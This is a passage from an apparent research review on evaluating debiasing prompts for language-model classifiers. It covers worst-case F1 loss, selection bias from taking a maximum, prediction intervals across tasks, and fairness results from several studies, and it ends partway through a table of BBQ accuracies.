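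| Dataset | Average accuracy, without and with the instruction | Worst group's accuracy, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 85.75% / 87.41% | 59.25% / 52.81% |
| MNLI | 84.79% / 80.56% | 76.54% / 77.95% |

The instruction lowered average accuracy most on MNLI and didn't lower it on CivilComments. But the worst-off group on CivilComments lost more than 6 points, and a moderator who checks only the overall score on each task would miss this loss and approve the instruction for CivilComments.

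### Why the largest observed loss is partly luck

Every F1 change measured on 200 texts contains some random error. The largest observed loss tends to be too high, because choosing the maximum favours results where the error made the method look worse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated.

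The proof is short. Let L̂ₜ be the measured loss in setting t, and Lₜ the true loss, and assume that each measurement is right on average. The largest measured loss is at least as big as the measured loss in any one setting, including the setting that is truly the worst. Taking averages over many repeats of the study gives

$$E\big[\max_t \hat{L}_t\big] \;\geq\; \max_t E\big[\hat{L}_t\big] = \max_t L_t$$

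The size of the error depends on the number of comparisons and the noise in each. Suppose a method has no effect, and the tasks have two equally common labels that the model gets right 80% of the time. Macro F1 is then close to accuracy, and its standard error on 200 texts is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 0.028. If the researchers test the two prompts on separate samples of this size, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.04.

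Using the same texts for both prompts removes much of this noise. Suppose 20 of the 200 answers change, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error is then √20 / 200, or about 0.022. The next table gives the average worst-case loss for this useless but harmless method, assuming the comparisons are independent.

| Number of comparisons | Separate samples | Same texts, 20 random changes |
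|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| 12 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| 60 | 0.093 | 0.052 |

With OOC's 12 comparisons, a worst-case loss of 0.065 could therefore be entirely noise. The last row is relevant to comparing OOC with the fairness instructions. Cotta and Maddison tested two of the six instructions on all four labelled datasets and the other four on three, which makes 60 comparisons. The worst loss among 60 comparisons will usually be larger than the worst among 12, even if the methods are equally good. A fair comparison would evaluate one instruction at a time, over the same settings as OOC.

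Noise also affects which setting comes out worst. Macro F1 is less stable when one label is rare. In the example with 20 toxic comments, its standard error is about 0.046, so the difference between scores on two separate samples has a standard error of about 0.066. A harmless method would show a loss of 0.10 or more in about 6% of such comparisons, and in at least one of three models nearly a fifth of the time. Toxic Comments is therefore a likely setting for the largest loss to occur by chance. The paper doesn't specify whether OOC and the standard prompt were scored on the same 200 texts. If they were, the 0.10 loss is much harder to attribute to chance, though the true loss may still be smaller.

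*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this instability when comparing prompts by their worst-group results. On CivilComments, the worst group stayed the same in fewer than half of the resampled datasets, and four of the eight identities were the worst-off group under at least one prompt. On two other benchmarks, the worst group stayed the same about nine times out of ten. The worst-group score was also the least likely of the tested statistics to replicate on all three benchmarks.

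### Why the true worst case may be larger

Adding a fifth dataset can raise the maximum loss measured over four, but cannot lower it. If the fifth were drawn from the same source as the first four, it would have a one in five chance of showing the largest loss for a given model. A task less like the tested ones could show an even larger loss.

No amount of testing can guarantee that future losses won't exceed the observed maximum. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that one can't solve for the worst case over all possible settings from a limited set of examples without restricting how the settings can differ. Treating 0.10 as a ceiling assumes that no future forum, hospital or shop will be harder for OOC than the ones already tested. Cotta and Maddison don't claim this, and they warn that their experiments aren't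 sufficient to justify using language models in very sensitive areas, such as making or enforcing public policy.

The upward error from noise and the downward error from missing tasks don't cancel out predictably. Larger samples reduce only the error from noise. Adding tasks reduces the error from missing tasks, but if the total number of labelled texts is fixed, each task gets fewer of them and the noise increases.

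### What to report instead

A maximum loss is much more useful alongside the individual results, so researchers should publish the F1 change for every task and model, with a confidence interval for each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting differences between models with paired standard errors, which account for both models answering the same questions. The same advice applies when comparing two prompts.

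Pairing can make a large difference at this sample size. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. At 50% accuracy, two models tested on separate questions would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. If both models answered the same questions, a gap of 8 points would typically be enough. Averaging repeated answers to each question as well would lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

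Three runs on 200 comments still give a sample of 200 comments, not 600, because repeated answers don't add new texts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can account for this by grouping the answers by question.

F1 needs its own kind of interval because it isn't a simple average. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a method that starts from the confusion table:

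1. Add 1 to each of the four counts.
2. Draw thousands of plausible sets of proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to 1, using those counts.
3. Calculate F1 for each set.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

In their simulations with up to 100 examples, these intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they should, while intervals from the bootstrap (resampling the existing data) missed it too often. In the moderation example, the interval for macro F1 before the change is roughly 0.67 to 0.84, which is wider than the 0.10 loss the moderator wants to detect. To get an interval for the loss itself, the moderator can sort the comments into eight cells by true label, answer without the intervention, and answer with it, then calculate the difference in F1 for each draw.

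Twelve separate intervals bring back part of the selection problem. If each has a 95% chance of containing the true change and they are independent, the chance that at least one misses is 46%. Intervals at the 99.6% level would keep the chance of any miss to about 5%, but they would be almost 50% wider.

Bootstrapping the maximum is a poor way to estimate worst-case loss. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the gaps between groups, such as the best result minus the worst, are too high when the data are noisy. Resampling adds more noise. In 1,000 simulations of 100 groups with identical true accuracy, none of the bootstrapped 95% intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value, zero.

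The simplest remedy is to test the worst setting again on fresh texts. Suppose OOC loses 0.10 on the first 200 comments and 0.06 on a new sample. The second figure is the better estimate for that setting, because nobody selected it for being bad. Averaging the two would bring back some of the selection bias. A larger new sample also makes the estimate more precise. If a tenth of the answers change, 1,000 texts give a standard error of about 0.01 on a balanced task, compared with 0.022 for 200.

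The retest estimates the loss only in the setting that looked worst, whereas the original maximum was meant to capture the largest loss across all settings. Another setting may have a larger true loss that looked smaller by chance. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a review of corrections for this kind of selection, similarly notes that the right correction depends on whether one wants to know the value of the chosen option or has some other goal. A researcher who can afford more labels should retest the two or three worst settings.

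### Choosing by the average or by the worst case

Suppose two methods reduce bias equally well and have the following true F1 changes, so that noise isn't an issue.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.11 | −0.010 | 0.11 |
| Method B | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.025 | 0.03 |

Method A has a higher average score than method B but a larger worst-case loss. A is the better choice for a company that runs all four tasks equally often and cares only about its total score. B becomes the better choice if tasks like the fourth make up more than about 36% of the company's work. Someone with a single new task and no labels can't work out that share, and may prefer B because its losses are small on every task.

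Averaging also lets a gain on one task offset a loss on another. That may be reasonable for two sets of product reviews, but it's harder to defend if task 4 is reading clinical notes, because better review rankings don't help patients whose alcohol abuse goes unnoticed.

Choosing a method by its worst case can be far too cautious. Taken literally, this rule would exclude debiasing altogether, because leaving the prompt alone has an F1 loss of zero on every task. Eastwood and colleagues write that methods built for the worst case tend to be overly conservative and that worst-case outcomes are unlikely in practice. They suggest choosing by a quantile instead, such as the loss that a method stays below on 90% of tasks. The user sets the percentage, and 100% gives the worst case.

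A quantile is a sensible target when there are dozens of tasks. With four, the 90th percentile is almost the same as the maximum, and Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a precise estimate takes many settings. The maximum is more useful as a limit than as something to minimize. A hospital could decide in advance to rule out methods with a loss above 0.03, then pick the remaining method that reduces bias the most. A forum that can restore a wrongly deleted comment within the hour could set the limit higher.

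## Variance across tasks: the same method gains on one dataset and loses on another

Worst-case loss depends on a single result, while the standard deviation of the F1 change across tasks uses all of them and gives a rough idea of what to expect on an untested task. Cotta and Maddison reported that fairness instructions varied more across tasks than OOC did, but they showed the F1 changes only in graphs. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives macro F1 and bias scores for eight other prompt-based methods on six tasks, so readers can calculate the standard deviation themselves.

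In these few-shot methods, the user puts 16 labelled examples in the prompt and tries to make the model fairer by choosing which examples to include. Unlike the debiasing prompts discussed so far, these prompts do not tell the model to ignore race or sex, so the results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot instructions.

### Eight ways to choose sixteen examples

Li and colleagues created the six tasks by pairing each of three datasets with two protected attributes. Adult has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. Compas covers 6,172 criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether each will reoffend. Credit covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, and the model predicts whether each will miss their next payment. The protected attributes are sex and race for Adult and Compas, and sex and age for Credit.

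A program turned each row into text of the form "age is 40, and occupation is Sales", and GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, made the prediction. The researchers ran everything three times, each time with a new random split of 80% training data and 20% test data, and averaged the results. The baseline was a zero-shot prompt. They compared it with these methods:

- Random: 16 examples drawn at random from the training data.
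- Label flipping: examples with some labels deliberately changed, to weaken the link between group and outcome.
- S1: half the examples from each group, and half with each label.
- S2: all the examples from the disadvantaged group, half with each label.
- S3: all the examples from the disadvantaged group, and all with the favourable label.
- FCG-S1, FCG-S2 and FCG-S3: the same proportions as S1, S2 and S3, with examples that a search program selects.

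Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, devised the search, Fairness via Clustering-Genetic (FCG). In their experiments on Adult, it worked as follows:

1. The program divides the training data into four subgroups by sex and income, then uses clustering to pick 40 varied people from each.
2. It draws a set of examples and tests the resulting prompt on 60 other people.
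3. It gives the examples in that set a score, based half on the improvement in F-score and half on the improvement in equalized odds.
4. It repeats the draw ten times, favouring examples with high scores, and puts the top-ranked examples in the final prompt.

With only 60 people, 15 in each combination of sex and income, one changed prediction moves a rate by almost 7 percentage points, so the search can easily select examples that did well by chance.

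### The changes in F1

The table gives each method's macro F1 minus the zero-shot score, calculated from the results of Li and colleagues.

| Method | Adult, sex | Adult, race | Compas, sex | Compas, race | Credit, sex | Credit, age | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.011 | +0.001 | −0.061 | −0.026 | +0.036 | +0.056 | −0.001 | 0.042 |
| Label flipping | −0.066 | −0.035 | −0.129 | −0.208 | +0.038 | +0.055 | −0.058 | 0.100 |
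| S1 | −0.009 | −0.015 | −0.010 | −0.036 | +0.060 | +0.054 | +0.007 | 0.040 |
| S2 | −0.020 | −0.007 | −0.048 | −0.031 | +0.005 | +0.058 | −0.007 | 0.037 |
| S3 | −0.001 | +0.005 | −0.014 | −0.034 | +0.018 | +0.057 | +0.005 | 0.031 |
| FCG-S1 | −0.042 | −0.047 | −0.053 | −0.138 | +0.031 | +0.043 | −0.034 | 0.066 |
| FCG-S2 | +0.009 | +0.008 | −0.028 | −0.023 | +0.049 | +0.041 | +0.009 | 0.032 |
| FCG-S3 | −0.003 | −0.069 | −0.036 | −0.140 | +0.033 | +0.025 | −0.032 | 0.065 |

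All eight methods raised scores on both Credit tasks and lowered them on both Compas tasks. Random examples had an average effect of almost exactly zero, but they lowered scores by 0.061 on one task and raised them by 0.056 on another.

The macro F1 gains on Credit came with lower accuracy. Most customers in the data don't default, and without examples GPT-4o mini rarely predicted default. Its recall, averaged over the two labels, was 0.557 on Credit-Sex, where giving everyone the same answer would score 0.5. With examples, it predicted default more often. FCG-S1 raised macro F1 on Credit-Sex by 0.031, while accuracy fell from 0.779 to 0.639. On Adult-Sex, the same method raised accuracy from 0.768 to 0.817 and lowered macro F1 by 0.042. If Li and colleagues had reported only accuracy, FCG-S1 would have seemed to help on Adult and do serious harm on Credit.

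### What to expect on a new task

A confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely researchers have estimated the average effect. Someone with a new task needs a prediction interval, which gives the range of effects in individual settings. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with 22 trials of exercise for people with heart failure. Exercise improved quality of life by about 7 points on average, and the confidence interval was well away from zero, but the prediction interval ran from an improvement of 20 points to a deterioration of 5.

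Their formula combines the variation between studies with the uncertainty about the mean. If every task counts equally and the observed spread s stands in for the true variation, it becomes

$$\bar{d} \;\pm\; t_{K-1,\,0.975}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}}$$

Here d̄ is the mean F1 change, K is the number of tasks, and t is a multiplier from the t-distribution, 2.571 for six tasks. For FCG-S1, −0.034 ± 2.571 × 0.066 × 1.08 gives a 95% prediction interval of about −0.22 to +0.15. For S1, the interval is about −0.10 to +0.12.

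Siemens and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of new settings in which the effect would pass a meaningful threshold. If that threshold is a loss of more than 0.05, the share estimated from the same t-distribution is about 42% for FCG-S1 and 12% for S1. Reporting only S1's average gain of 0.007 would hide this risk.

All of these figures are probably too optimistic, because the six tasks aren't independent. Adult-Sex and Adult-Race use the same census records and the same question about income, and differ only in the protected attribute. The statistical model behind the interval assumes independent draws, as *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) explains. A more cautious calculation first averages the two tasks from each dataset, leaving three results. The multiplier then rises to 4.303, and the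 interval for FCG-S1 widens to about −0.37 to +0.30. For S1 it becomes −0.21 to +0.22. These intervals rule out very little, because three datasets are too few to establish how much a method varies.

Mátrai and colleagues also warn against reading any single prediction interval literally. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects and a minority covered far too few, yet average coverage could still be close to 95%. Researchers can't tell which kind of interval they have. The interval also applies only to comparable tasks, and forum comments are not much like rows of census data.

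### Sampling noise and real differences

Some of the spread would appear even if a method had the same true effect everywhere. Lum and colleagues give a formula for separating the two when comparing groups of people, and it works for tasks as well:

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

The choice of test cases adds little noise. Compas has the smallest test sets, with about 1,234 people each, while those for Adult and Credit are much larger. On Compas, if a third of the answers change when the prompt includes examples, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.016 for one run and 0.009 for an average of three. If we treat F1 like accuracy, the average sampling variance over the three datasets is roughly 0.00004. The observed variance for FCG-S1 is 0.0043, about a hundred times as large.

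The choice of examples adds more noise. Hu and colleagues tested five random sets of examples on Adult with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With S2, the F-score for high earners ranged from 0.670 to 0.743, with a standard deviation of 0.031. With S1, the standard deviation was only 0.006. (For S2, they report a standard error of 0.006, but they seem to have divided the standard deviation by five instead of by the square root of five. The correct figure is about 0.014.)

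If every method in the study by Li and colleagues were as sensitive to the choice of examples as S2 was, and each run drew new ones, averaging three runs would leave a standard error of about 0.018. Subtracting both kinds of noise reduces the spread from 0.066 to about 0.063 for FCG-S1 and from 0.040 to about 0.035 for S1. Most of the variation therefore seems real, in that repeating the study on the same datasets would give a similar pattern.

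The agreement among the eight methods supports this, but less strongly than it appears to, because all eight changes on a task are measured against the same zero-shot score. If that score were too low by chance, every method would seem to gain.

### Having examples and choosing them well

Comparing FCG with the zero-shot baseline mixes two effects, because FCG's examples give the model labelled data as well as a fairer selection. Comparing FCG-S1 with randomly chosen examples isolates the effect of the selection.

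| Task | FCG-S1 minus zero-shot | FCG-S1 minus random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.042 | −0.031 |
| Adult, race | −0.047 | −0.048 |
| Compas, sex | −0.053 | +0.008 |
| Compas, race | −0.138 | −0.112 |
| Credit, sex | +0.031 | −0.005 |
| Credit, age | +0.043 | −0.013 |
| **Mean** | **−0.034** | **−0.034** |
| **Spread** | **0.066** | **0.043** |

Compared with random examples, the gains on Credit disappear, so they came from having any examples at all. Most of the loss on Compas-Sex disappears too, since random examples did just as badly there. The mean stays the same by coincidence. FCG-S1's worst loss is now 0.112, and the 95% prediction interval narrows to about −0.15 to +0.09.

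The right baseline depends on the user's current prompt. A bank that already includes examples in its prompt should use the right-hand column. A bank considering replacing a zero-shot prompt should use the left-hand column, because both effects would apply.

### F1 and bias together

A loss of F1 may be acceptable if fairness improves enough. Li and colleagues used three bias measures, each ideally zero. Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between the two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the same gap among people whose true label is favourable. Average odds difference (AOD) is the average of that gap and the corresponding gap among people whose true label is unfavourable. If S is the true label, the SI-bias would be the larger of the two gaps that AOD averages.

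| Task | F1 change with FCG-S1 | EOD, zero-shot | EOD, FCG-S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.042 | 0.179 | 0.028 |
| Adult, race | −0.047 | 0.161 | 0.054 |
| Compas, sex | −0.053 | 0.149 | 0.222 |
| Compas, race | −0.138 | 0.778 | 0.224 |
| Credit, sex | +0.031 | 0.194 | 0.017 |
| Credit, age | +0.043 | 0.023 | 0.036 |

On Compas-Race, the model with the zero-shot prompt correctly predicted that defendants would not reoffend at rates that differed by 78 percentage points between the racial groups, among those who did not go on to reoffend. FCG-S1 cut this gap to 22 points, but F1 fell by 0.138.

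Part of that improvement probably came from the model telling defendants apart less well. Without examples, it was 31 points more likely to predict reoffending for people who did reoffend than for people who didn't. With FCG-S1, the difference was only 13 points, which is closer to the zero points of an unbiased but useless classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

Improving fairness on this dataset does not require the loss in F1. Correlation Tuning, a conventional method that adjusts the training data before a classifier learns from it, reached an EOD of 0.058 and a macro F1 of 0.640 on the same task, compared with 0.236 and 0.641 for classifiers without it.

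Eight methods tested on six tasks give 48 combinations. In 24 of them, both EOD and F1 fell, as a trade-off between fairness and performance would predict. Both measures improved in 11 and both got worse in 4. In the other 9, both F1 and EOD rose. Eight of those nine were on Credit-Age, where the zero-shot prompt already produced very little bias. On Credit-Sex, which uses the same customers and question, all eight methods reduced EOD and raised F1. A bank that checked only for sex bias would have good reason to add the examples and would not notice that the predictions now differed more by age.

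### Fairness instructions on similar data

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, tested something closer to a debiasing prompt. A language model wrote a one-sentence fairness instruction, received the resulting selection rates for men and women, and wrote another instruction, repeating this for 100 rounds. The final prompt contained no examples. The researchers ran this procedure with three models on four datasets and reported accuracy instead of F1.

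With Mistral 7B, a small open model, the chosen instructions changed accuracy by −0.02 on Adult, +0.08 on German Credit, −0.01 on a task about public health insurance and −0.05 on a newer income dataset. These four changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.056. Across all three models, the changes ranged from −0.05 to +0.11. The largest gain was for Mixtral on German Credit, where accuracy with the original prompt was only 47%.

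The instructions brought men's and women's selection rates closer together in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This result is less impressive because Cherepanova and colleagues used the test set itself to find instructions with good demographic parity. Equalized odds, which they did not optimize, got worse in 4 of the 12 combinations. They also used 50 labelled examples to choose among instructions by accuracy, so the prompts were not strictly zero-shot. An instruction that someone writes once and never tests wouldn't have these advantages.

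### Conventional classifiers and newer models

Li and colleagues also tested eight conventional debiasing methods on four kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and a small neural network. These methods averaged 9.3% higher F1 than the prompt-based methods and between 48% and 60% less bias, depending on the measure. The differences were statistically significant in 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance and 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness.

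The conventional methods also varied less across the six tasks. The spread of their F1 changes, measured against classifiers with no debiasing, ranged from 0.003 to 0.033, compared with 0.031 to 0.100 for the prompt-based methods, measured against a zero-shot baseline. The comparison isn't quite fair, because averaging the conventional results over four classifiers smooths them. Also, the debiased classifiers and their baseline both learned from the full training data, whereas the zero-shot baseline had no examples. When the prompt baseline uses random examples instead, S1's spread drops to 0.025, within the conventional range, but FCG-S1's is still 0.043.

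Conventional debiasing methods can affect F1 differently when combined with a language model. One of them, LTDD, removes the parts of each feature that are linked to the protected attribute. On Adult-Sex, it lowered the F1 of conventional classifiers from 0.784 to 0.775, but when Li and colleagues applied it to the data before fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, F1 fell from 0.814 to 0.568.

GPT-4o mini is a weak model, so the researchers repeated the prompt-based tests with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Conventional methods still did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the check covered only Adult, so it can't show whether stronger models vary less from dataset to dataset. But the models differed widely on a single task. On Adult-Race, label flipping lowered GPT-5's F1 from 0.772 to 0.523 but barely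 changed Gemini's, which went from 0.743 to 0.746.

### How a balanced test set changes the results

Earlier studies of these methods reported much better results. Hu and colleagues, for instance, found that examples from the disadvantaged group made predictions fairer without reducing accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the better results to the test sets, which contained equal numbers of people from each combination of group and label. To check, they compared balanced samples of 512 people from Adult with random samples of the same size. Averaged over the eight methods, SPD was 138% higher on the random samples, EOD 50% higher and AOD 36% higher.

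Breaking these averages down by task, and adding the results from the main experiment, changes the picture considerably.

| Measure | Attribute | Balanced sample of 512 | Random sample of 512 | Main experiment, larger random test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Sex | 0.065 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| SPD | Race | 0.042 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| EOD | Sex | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| EOD | Race | 0.076 | 0.162 | 0.070 |
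| AOD | Sex | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.085 |
| AOD | Race | 0.061 | 0.107 | 0.066 |

The rise in SPD is real, and it occurs because high earners make up a larger share of men than of women in the natural data. According to counts in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023), 30.4% of the men in Adult are high earners and 10.9% of the women. A perfect classifier would therefore have an SPD of 0.195 on the natural data and zero on a balanced sample. Any classifier with equal error rates for both sexes would also have an SPD of zero on the balanced sample. On the natural data, its SPD would be 0.195 times the difference between the rates at which it flags high earners and low earners. If it flags 70% of high earners and 10% of low earners, its SPD is 0.6 × 0.195, or about 0.12.

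EOD and AOD shouldn't change with the mix in this way, because they compare people who have the same true label. The share of high-earning women whom the model classifies correctly doesn't depend on how many of them the tester includes. Neither measure rose noticeably for sex. Both rose for race, but they were close to the balanced figures in the main experiment, which used the same natural mix and far more people.

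Much of this is due to small subgroups. A random sample of 512 contains about 19 high-earning women, compared with 128 in a balanced one. The shortage is worse for race, because White people make up 86% of the Adult test data that Lum and colleagues used. That leaves about 72 other people in a random sample of 512, with at most about 17 high earners among them if they are no more likely than average to be high earners. Noise raises EOD, as it does SI-bias. If the true gap were 0.07 and the model recognised about 70% of high earners, the measured EOD would average about 0.08 on a balanced sample and 0.11 to 0.13 on a random one.

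That accounts for roughly half of the rise to 0.162. Chance could account for the rest, because there were only three random samples and the eight methods presumably shared them. Li and colleagues found the balanced setting significantly better in four of six comparisons, but their test treated three runs of nine prompting methods, including the zero-shot baseline, as 27 separate observations.

Noise has also made gaps between groups hard to measure in other studies. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), the gender gap in how often classifiers recognised surgeons sometimes changed direction between small samples. At one sample size, the classifiers predicted only 41 surgeons. Lum and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the Adult dataset and found apparently significant differences between racial groups in the share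 of high earners it recognised. After they corrected for noise, they could no longer rule out that the shares were equal.

Balancing the samples also made FCG-S1's effect on F1 look worse. For sex, the method lowered macro F1 from 0.735 to 0.637 on the balanced samples, but only from 0.732 to 0.728 on the random ones. For race, it lowered macro F1 by 0.093 on the balanced samples and raised it by 0.012 on the random ones. Balanced test sets therefore can't explain why Hu and colleagues saw F-scores rise with FCG. A likelier reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised only 45% of the high earners in their test without examples, so almost any examples could have helped.

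A tester can avoid most of these problems by using two samples, as Cotta and Maddison did. The sample for macro F1 and SPD needs the same mix of people that the model will be used on. The sample for EOD and AOD needs extra people from the rarest combinations of group and label, such as high-earning women, enough to give a stable rate.

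## Whether a prompt that works in one setting works in another

After a moderator finds a good debiasing prompt, the forum might switch to a newer model, a colleague might reword the prompt, or someone might add a page of house rules above the comment. The spread across datasets that Li and colleagues found came mostly from one model, GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't cover these changes.

### Pronouns and job stereotypes

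Sivakumar and colleagues compared eight debiasing prompts on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that mention two people by their jobs and refer to one of them with a pronoun. The model has to work out which one. To use invented examples, grammar determines the answer in half of the sentences, as in "The mechanic phoned the secretary and asked her to reschedule," but not in the other half, as in "The mechanic phoned the secretary because she was running late."

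The researchers measured accuracy on the unambiguous sentences only. They measured selection bias on all of them. If a model picks the mechanic in 70% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 20% of those with a female one, the gap for that job is 50 points. The bias score is the average size of these gaps over 40 jobs, whatever their direction, and zero is ideal:

$$\text{selection bias} = \frac{1}{40} \sum_{j} \big|\, P(\text{model picks } j \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } j \mid \text{female pronoun}) \,\big|$$

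On unambiguous sentences, this score depends closely on accuracy. Let p be the model's accuracy when the pronoun matches the stereotype for the person's job, and a its accuracy when it doesn't. If every wrong answer names the other person, the model picks the mechanic in (p + 1 − a)/2 of the sentences with a male pronoun and (a + 1 − p)/2 of those with a female one. The gap between these two shares is p − a. A prompt can therefore lower the bias by raising a, which corrects mistakes, or by lowering p, which only adds them.

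The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy, pronoun fits stereotype (p) | Accuracy, pronoun doesn't fit (a) | Average accuracy | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 98.38 | 91.49 | 94.93 | 27.79 |
| Plain instruction | 98.48 | 89.82 | 94.15 | 25.83 |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | 98.43 | 89.55 | 93.99 | 29.03 |
| Self-debiasing by a second prompt | 98.26 | 88.84 | 93.55 | 29.59 |
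| Instruction and self-reflection | 96.92 | 87.07 | 92.00 | 28.48 |
| Assigned role and self-reflection | 98.51 | 89.07 | 93.79 | 28.62 |
| Causality-based prompting | 91.39 | 89.29 | 90.34 | 5.67 |
| Counter-stereotype about "all" | 80.48 | 95.35 | 87.92 | 18.05 |
| Counter-stereotype about "most" | 95.43 | 96.62 | 96.03 | 9.33 |

Sivakumar and colleagues wrote eleven plain instructions by trial and error and reported the ones that worked best, so this row probably overstates how well such instructions work. Even so, the bias fell by only 2 points. It fell only on ambiguous sentences, and rose from 7.3 to 9.5 on unambiguous ones.

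The four methods in which the model reviews its own answer all raised bias slightly and lowered accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning did worse still, with a bias of 34.4 and an accuracy of 90.4%. The paper describes this as an improvement in fairness, but its figures show the opposite. In Cotta and Maddison's tests, step-by-step reasoning lowered bias more often than it raised it.

In causality-based prompting, the user asks a question with neutral placeholders and then asks it again with the original terms. This reduced bias on ambiguous sentences from 48.7 to 8.5. On unambiguous sentences, the accuracy gap between those that fit the stereotype and those that don't also shrank, but this was because accuracy fell sharply on the former and slightly on the latter.

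Only one of the eight methods improved both average accuracy and bias: adding a counter-stereotype to the prompt, such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women". The researchers also tried neutral sentences, such as "all people are alive", to check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect. These had almost no effect, with an average accuracy of 95.3% and a bias of 28.9.

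However, changing one word, from "most" to "all", lowered accuracy to 87.9% and nearly doubled the bias. The method is also awkward to use because the user has to know the relevant stereotype in advance and give the model a false statement about the world, which is risky if the task depends on facts.

### The same prompts on other models

The next table shows how each method changes average accuracy and selection bias, in percentage points, compared with the zero-shot prompt on the same model. A good method raises accuracy (a positive first number) and lowers selection bias (a negative second number).

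| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | −0.8 / −2.0 | −2.2 / +1.9 | −1.9 / +1.5 |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | −0.9 / +1.2 | +0.3 / −0.8 | −4.1 / +2.7 |
| Causality-based prompting | −4.6 / −22.1 | +0.4 / −3.9 | −15.8 / −10.3 |
| Counter-stereotype about "all" | −7.0 / −9.7 | −6.6 / +19.1 | −9.0 / −12.8 |
| Counter-stereotype about "most" | +1.1 / −18.5 | −2.9 / +8.2 | −0.2 / −16.0 |

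Causality-based prompting reduced bias on all three models, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a tiny gain to a loss of almost 16 points. The counter-stereotype about "most" members of a job worked very well on Llama 3 8B but nearly doubled the bias of Llama 3 70B, from 9.9 to 18.1. The larger model had much less bias to start with, so the same prompt pushed it past neutral, and its choices then tended to go against the stereotypes.

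Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, but the paper reports the same zero-shot results for it as for Llama 3 8B, to two decimal places. One set is probably a copying error. The neutral sentences support the Llama figures, so the Mistral baseline is more doubtful.

Whether self-debiasing reduces bias also depends on the prompt it replaces. On Falcon 40B, self-debiasing by explanation gave a bias score of 30.9, which was higher than the 28.2 from the ordinary zero-shot prompt but slightly lower than the 32.3 from the method's own baseline prompt.

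Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that debiasing prompts may work better on models that reason better. They compared the results with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, where Falcon 40B got 14.0%, Llama 3 8B 29.6% and Llama 3 70B 46.7%. The accuracy losses from causality-based prompting fit this order, but the reductions in bias don't. Bias fell by 80% on Llama 3 8B but by less than 40% on both the weaker Falcon 40B and the stronger Llama 3 70B. Three models are too few to show whether reasoning ability makes the difference.

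*When LLMs Imagine People* found that larger and newer models were not consistently fairer either, and that some biases that had faded came back in later releases. In the audit, 12 OpenAI and Mistral models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, each invented 10,000 people, and the results were used to measure how strongly traits such as gender and ethnicity were associated with occupation, education and social class. Inventing people is a different task from classifying texts, but the findings are a good reason to repeat a bias test after every change of model.

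### The same model on other questions

A prompt can also lower accuracy by different amounts on the same model. Sivakumar and colleagues tested three of the methods with Llama 3 8B on BBQ questions whose answers are in the text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Subject of the question | No debiasing | Causality-based prompting | Self-debiasing by a second prompt | Assigned role and self-reflection |
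|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.7 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| Nationality | 91.4 | 80.7 | 81.9 | 71.3 |
| Physical appearance | 76.5 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| Religion | 80.6 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 55.6 |
| Socio-economic status | 94.0 | 90.3 | 78.8 | 72.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 92.1 | 89.7 | 79.8 | 53.6 |

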